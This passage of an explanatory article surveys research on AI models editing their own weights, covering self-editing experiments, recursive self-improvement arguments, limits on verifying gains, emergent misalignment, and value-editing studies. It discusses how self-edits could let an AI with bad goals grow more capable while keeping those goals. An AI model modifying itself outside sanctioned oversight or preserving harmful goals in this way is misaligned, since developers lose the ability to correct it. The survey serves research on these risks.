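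Perceptual skills are much harder to pass on this way. When Opus wrote networks to recognize objects from the raw pixels of small photographs, the networks got 21 to 28 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Opus can describe what a frog looks like, but it can't say what weight each pixel should have. Having a skill doesn't give a model access to the weights behind it, and a network of a different design couldn't use those weights.

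An editor can get around this by using its skill instead of describing it. In another experiment on the same photographs, a pretrained vision model first converted each picture into tokens with recognizable meanings. Opus looked at five training pictures for each token, named the objects in them and built a table from its answers. The result was 96.1 percent correct without any human labels. Gradient training did about as well with 100 labels, so most of the ability came from the vision model.

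An editor could use the same approach for other skills it has but can't describe, by answering many questions and computing weights from the answers. This would remove the need for outside data, but the computation would again closely resemble training. The approach also can't supply facts the editor never learned, such as the result of an election held after its training ended.

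## How far could an AI improve itself by editing instead of retraining?

If a model can repair its own weights, the repaired version could work on the next fault, and so on. The idea is much older than language models. Fan and colleagues quote Alan Turing, who suggested in 1947 that a machine could learn from experience by altering its own instructions. Jürgen Schmidhuber later described the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is useful. The 27-billion-parameter model that edited itself in 2026 relied on tests instead, which are easier to obtain than proofs but don't guarantee that a change is useful.

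### Stall or explosion

The best-known argument about self-modification is in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. He argued that a process good at developing other processes should either stall or improve explosively when it works on itself, and that progress at a human pace is very unlikely. People have improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years with much the same brains, but an AI could rewrite the algorithm it runs on, including the part that does the rewriting.

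A simple model shows why the outcome could be so sensitive. Suppose the first round of self-editing gains g, and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. If r is below 1, the total after many rounds approaches

g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r)

If the first round gains 6 points and each later round gains half as much as the one before (r = 0.5), the total never exceeds 12 points, however long the loop runs. If r is above 1, every round gains more than the last. Steady progress requires r to stay close to 1, which would be a coincidence. But r could also start above 1 and fall as the easy improvements run out, so that progress speeds up and then levels off.

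"Recursive self-improvement" now often refers to AI systems that automate ordinary AI research. Such systems choose data, tune settings, run experiments and train a successor. They can speed up progress without understanding how they or their successors work inside, but every round needs a training run. Yudkowsky's version instead requires an AI that understands its own workings well enough to change them directly. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, includes both kinds. In it, AI systems automate research, and one of them eventually learns enough about its own circuitry to clean it up.

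The self-editing experiments of 2026 fall in between. The 27B model changed its own weights directly, but it learned about them as an outside researcher would, by writing Python programs and running tests, and it gained no special insight from being the model under study.

### Patching a compiled program

Takehi and colleagues expect language models that reason about weights to soon replace simple optimizers such as Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights in training. Fan and colleagues call the separation between training a model and using it "a limit of our tools" and imagine models that keep rewriting themselves between tasks. Goedecke compares editing weights to patching a compiled program. It can be done, but programmers normally change the source code and recompile it, which for a neural network means training it again.

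Experience so far supports Goedecke. Better models have come from more computation, human research and experiments, and hardly at all from editing weights directly. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because until recently nobody had an editor that could examine a network for 20 hours without stopping.

The comparison with compiled programs is also imperfect. A programmer can find the line of source code that causes a fault, but reading the training text doesn't reveal which passages made a model loop. Editing the weights can fix such a fault without identifying what caused it, but so can training, which also stopped the loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Editing would have a clearer advantage if it could fix faults that training can't.

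### A small model edits itself in rounds

*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's repeated edits to itself build on one another. It used Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model whose loops Astra had repaired. In each round, the model saw a list of its 318 editable weight tensors (arrays of numbers), picked one or two, received some of their values and statistics, and proposed a change. A program applied the change to a copy and tested it on two batches of practice problems. If the copy solved enough additional problems in total and did no worse on either batch, it replaced the model. The edited model then solved the problems and proposed the next edit.

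Starting from the original weights, the best run on GSM8K raised accuracy from 11.8 to 61.0 percent, and the best on MATH-500 raised it from 7.0 to 24.7 percent. Continuing from selected models raised the highest scores to 62.2 percent on GSM8K and 32.2 percent on MATH-500. One of the successful edits changed only 16 numbers, which control how quickly information from earlier text fades in the first layer.

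The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. In the edit that produced the 61.0 percent score, it read that a tensor's average was −1.979, multiplied a neighbouring tensor by that number and added the number to the first tensor. Its explanation was that someone had mistakenly multiplied the weights by −1.9795 and that the edit would undo this, but undoing it would have required dividing. The number of correct practice answers still rose from 32 to 165 out of 256. The explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", which the model had copied from an answer to a practice problem.

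Even the AI's choice of layer came from the order in which the layers were listed. The first layer happened to contain the numbers that mattered, and 62 percent of valid edits changed it when it was listed first, compared with 2.9 percent when the order was random.

Ling and colleagues also replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits under the same rules. On GSM8K, random search reached 32.8 percent at best, compared with 31.9 percent for self-editing with the randomly ordered list. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3 percent. Random search found no improvement there with the same number of attempts, and reached 13.6 percent with about 70 percent more attempts. So the model's edits were somewhat better than random ones on one of the two tests. They did not run random search with the ordered list, the list that produced the largest gains.

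The model didn't become a better editor, which is the result most relevant to Yudkowsky's argument. On average, an editor that kept its original weights did about as well as one that changed along with the problem-solving copy. Most runs also stalled. Three of the runs that Ling and colleagues chose in advance to represent the ordinary case continued for eight rounds, starting from models that self-editing had already improved on MATH-500. One gained three points, one ended where it started and one fell from 28.4 to 23.4 percent.

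This is weak evidence against self-improvement in general, because the setup made it hard for the editor to benefit. The model solved problems with thinking turned on but proposed edits with thinking turned off. Its main gains came from breaking loops in its thinking, which was unlikely to help an editor that didn't think. It also had no tools for analyzing its weights. The 27B model had such tools and edited with thinking turned on, but every session started from the original weights, so no edited model edited itself again. Fan and colleagues leave that to future work.

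### Where the gains run out

An edit that removes an obstacle can recover only the accuracy lost to that obstacle. The 27B model got about 86 percent of its finished answers right, so an edit that let it finish every answer would raise its accuracy only to about that level, or less if the unfinished problems were harder than average. To score higher, the model would have to get better at mathematics. Ling and colleagues found the same pattern in the small model, where nearly every answer an edit corrected was one the original model had never finished.

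Further gains also become harder to measure. Suppose a model gets about half of a set of n problems right, and the edited and unedited versions each answer every problem once. The difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(0.5/n). For a true gain g to be twice that error, the test needs

n = 2/g²

Detecting a gain of 10 percentage points takes about 200 test problems, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 20,000. Running the original and edited models with the same random seeds can reduce these numbers, but halving the gain still quadruples the number of problems needed. An AI that repeatedly edits itself, fixing its largest faults first, therefore needs more and more computation to confirm each improvement.

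Without enough testing, the loop accumulates mistakes. In the runs with the randomly ordered list, Ling and colleagues tested each edit on two batches of 32 problems. They kept it if neither batch's score fell and the total rose by at least one correct answer. An edit with no effect would still pass this test about 30 percent of the time, because the model samples its answers at random and each batch has a slightly better than even chance of not getting worse. More than 40 percent of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on separate problems.

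Larger batches alone don't fix this. With 128 problems per batch and a required gain of three answers, a useless edit would still pass about a quarter of the time under the same assumptions. Larger batches mainly make it harder for seriously harmful edits to pass.

Choosing the best of many edits adds another error. If an editor tries 20 useless edits on a model that gets half its problems right, and tests each on 128 different problems, the best will typically appear about 8 percentage points better than it is. Testing that edit on new problems will usually reveal the error. But if the loop keeps using those same new problems to choose among edits, it will eventually select edits that happen to suit them.

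Better testing and editing would not increase how much the AI's network can store. The AI could replace useless information with useful information, but once everything it stores is worth keeping, it can add new facts only by losing old ones or adding parameters. This limits its knowledge more than its skills, since a general method can take up very little space.

A self-editing AI also starts with only the knowledge its network already has, so anything it can't work out must come from outside. Each of the first 27B self-editing sessions allowed 20 runs of up to 512 answers. Marking an answer right or wrong gives at most one bit, so the marks could supply at most about 10,000 bits, or 1.3 kilobytes, per session. That can be plenty for choosing among edits, but it is very little for learning a new subject.

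### Is editing cheaper than training?

Editing by reasoning needs no gradients, so an AI can do it on the hardware it normally runs on. The sessions that produced the 27B model's largest gains each took a few hours on a single graphics chip. Training a comparable model from scratch would take far more computation, but a short round of fine-tuning is a fairer comparison, and editing doesn't always beat it. Astra needed hours and 28 test runs to choose which weights to change to stop Qwen's loops. Syed trained away the same loops in minutes, and all of Syed's experiments cost about $49 in total.

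*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares editing with fine-tuning more systematically. It reports that when leading models used sixteen examples to edit weaker models to perform tasks, the finished edits worked about as well as fine-tuning. The editing models benefited from prior knowledge of the tasks. When they could use only the examples, just the strongest stayed close to fine-tuning. On models with 7 billion parameters, edits averaged 89.7 percent and LoRA, a fine-tuning method, averaged 73.0 percent, but the first figure covers only the six completed edits.

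The paper concludes that editing adds "legibility, not accuracy". Legibility could still be valuable to an AI that changes itself repeatedly, because the AI can read each edit, test it separately and undo it if a problem appears later. A training run, by contrast, usually changes so many weights that nobody can say what each change does.

Combining editing with training seems more promising than choosing one. Astra's edit of Qwen worked best together with a small trained edit. A model can also direct its own training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training examples and can choose settings for the update. Gradient training then changes the weights, so the model decides what to learn without having to work out where in the weights to put it.

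Rewriting a trained network can be harder than starting over. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, had two language models either repair a small trained network that steers a tractor or write one from blank weights. Both models did better in simulation when they started from blank weights. Even when repairing the trained network, one of the models, Claude Fable, set 227 of the network's weights to zero and wrote its own controller in the cleared space. Oksanen suggests that dense trained networks are hard to read. A language model is far denser, and an editor could not clear out any part of it so casually without damaging it.

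An AI with both tools would therefore probably train to acquire knowledge and broad skills, then edit to fix particular faults. Editing should come second because further training can wipe out weights that an editor has written. In the experiments with hand-written game players, the first stage of training destroyed most of the players' ability.

### Would an edited AI keep its goals?

Editing might preserve an AI's goals better than training a successor would. Developers can't reliably give a newly trained model exactly the goals they want, and an AI training its own successor would face the same problem. An edit starts from weights that already produce the AI's existing goals. If the AI knew which weights those were, it could leave them unchanged while improving its memory or arithmetic. This would be reassuring if its goals were good, but it would also let an AI with bad goals become more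 capable without risking a successor that didn't share them.

Nobody can currently locate a language model's goals precisely enough to edit the model without changing them. In a typical layer, any edit to a single matrix also changes the output for at least some other inputs, so at best the edit would change the goals too little to matter. It is hard to know how small a change is small enough, because a narrow change in training can have very broad effects.

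In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write code with security holes could make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The misbehaviour therefore came from the intention that the training examples implied, not from the code itself.

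The effect can appear after a weight change as small as a single rank-one LoRA update, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Astra's repair of Qwen also added a rank-one change to each of two layers, so an edit's small size and simple form don't guarantee narrow effects.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a few directions in the model's activations. These directions exist before fine-tuning, and training on any of four unrelated kinds of data uses them. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model without fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. This is unusually good evidence because the intervention works both ways. Zhang, Weckauff and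 colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's activations before fine-tuning help predict how misaligned its answers will be afterward.

On this account, an edit meant to improve a model's abilities could cause misalignment by pushing its activations in those directions. An editor who knows the directions could check for this before making the edit. Repairing the damage may be harder. In these experiments, editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the misaligned disposition, although another editing method might.

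*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safe behaviour that earlier training added. If so, an edit could do the same by disturbing weights that the safe behaviour depends on, even if the edit is far from any harmful direction. Repeated editing would be a particular concern, because small losses could add up even if every edit passed its test.

A third explanation is that training finds the broad solution because it is easier for the optimizer to reach than the narrow one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work suggesting this. An editor that chooses the weight changes directly does not have to choose the broad solution. If this explains most of the effect, emergent misalignment is partly a product of gradient training, and a careful edit could teach a model to write insecure code without making it malicious in general. Nobody has shown that an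 AI editor can do this.

The editor would need to do more than avoid obviously harmful material. *Knowingly Wrong* also cites a finding that fine-tuning a model on invalid solutions to maths problems made it more inclined toward "evilness". An edit that improves test scores through a faulty shortcut might have a similar effect, though that is speculation.

Even a direction with a clear meaning may have unexpected effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steered a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each worked for their own task but steered the model toward an unrelated task when added together. Because these vectors were trained to behave this way, they don't show how common the problem is. They do show that testing an edit at one strength is weak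 evidence of how a stronger version will behave, and that two edits that pass separate tests can still do something new when combined.

### Has anyone measured what happens to values?

No one seems to have published a measurement of a language model's values before and after an edit meant to improve its abilities. Fan and colleagues report results on mathematics and images. They recommend that people test every self-edited model for safety and approve it before use, but they report no safety tests themselves. Ling and colleagues tested only mathematics, and warn that self-editing could introduce behaviour their tests would miss.

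The reverse experiment exists for toy models. Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, edited values on purpose and checked whether other abilities survived. The model had to choose between two community workshops, one that would help more people and one that the organizers had already promised to run. It gave each option the score

number of people helped + weight of the promise

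Training had given an ordinary promise a weight of about 12 and a formal pledge a weight of about 24. Ji reduced these weights to 2.5 and 4.5, so that helping three more people would justify breaking an ordinary promise and helping five more would justify breaking a pledge.

The edited model made the new choice in every targeted case with an ordinary promise and in 83 percent of those with a pledge. It failed when it misread the number of people. Its accuracy on factual questions about the workshops didn't change, and it kept small-gap promises as often as before. This was possible because the model had a separate, visible number for each kind of promise. Ji leaves open whether anyone could find such numbers in an ordinary language model.

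Another of Ji's experiments shows that a test of values can easily mislead. Ji edited a simpler model so that asking it which workshop to choose triggered its calculation of which one helps more people. Its score rose from 0 to 100 percent on a test that counted every choice of the larger group as a success. But the edited model also broke every promise when the other workshop would help only one or two more people. A test that included only large differences in the number of people helped would have missed this.

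Comparing weights could provide a warning that doesn't depend on asking the right questions. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes training one copy of a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and another to show its opposite. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives a direction for the trait,

d = θ₊ − θ₋

Adding or subtracting this direction changes the model's behaviour. According to a summary of the work, there is preliminary evidence that developers can also use such directions to detect worrying traits as they emerge during training, without finding a prompt that triggers them. A developer could likewise compare the weight change from a self-edit with these directions. A small overlap wouldn't prove the edit harmless, because different weight changes can produce the same behaviour.

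Astra's repair of Qwen would be a convenient first case, since the edited model is public. But the original model's loops might also keep it from finishing its answers to questions about values, so an apparent change in values could just mean that the edited model finished its answers. Testing both versions with thinking on and off would help distinguish this from a real change in values.
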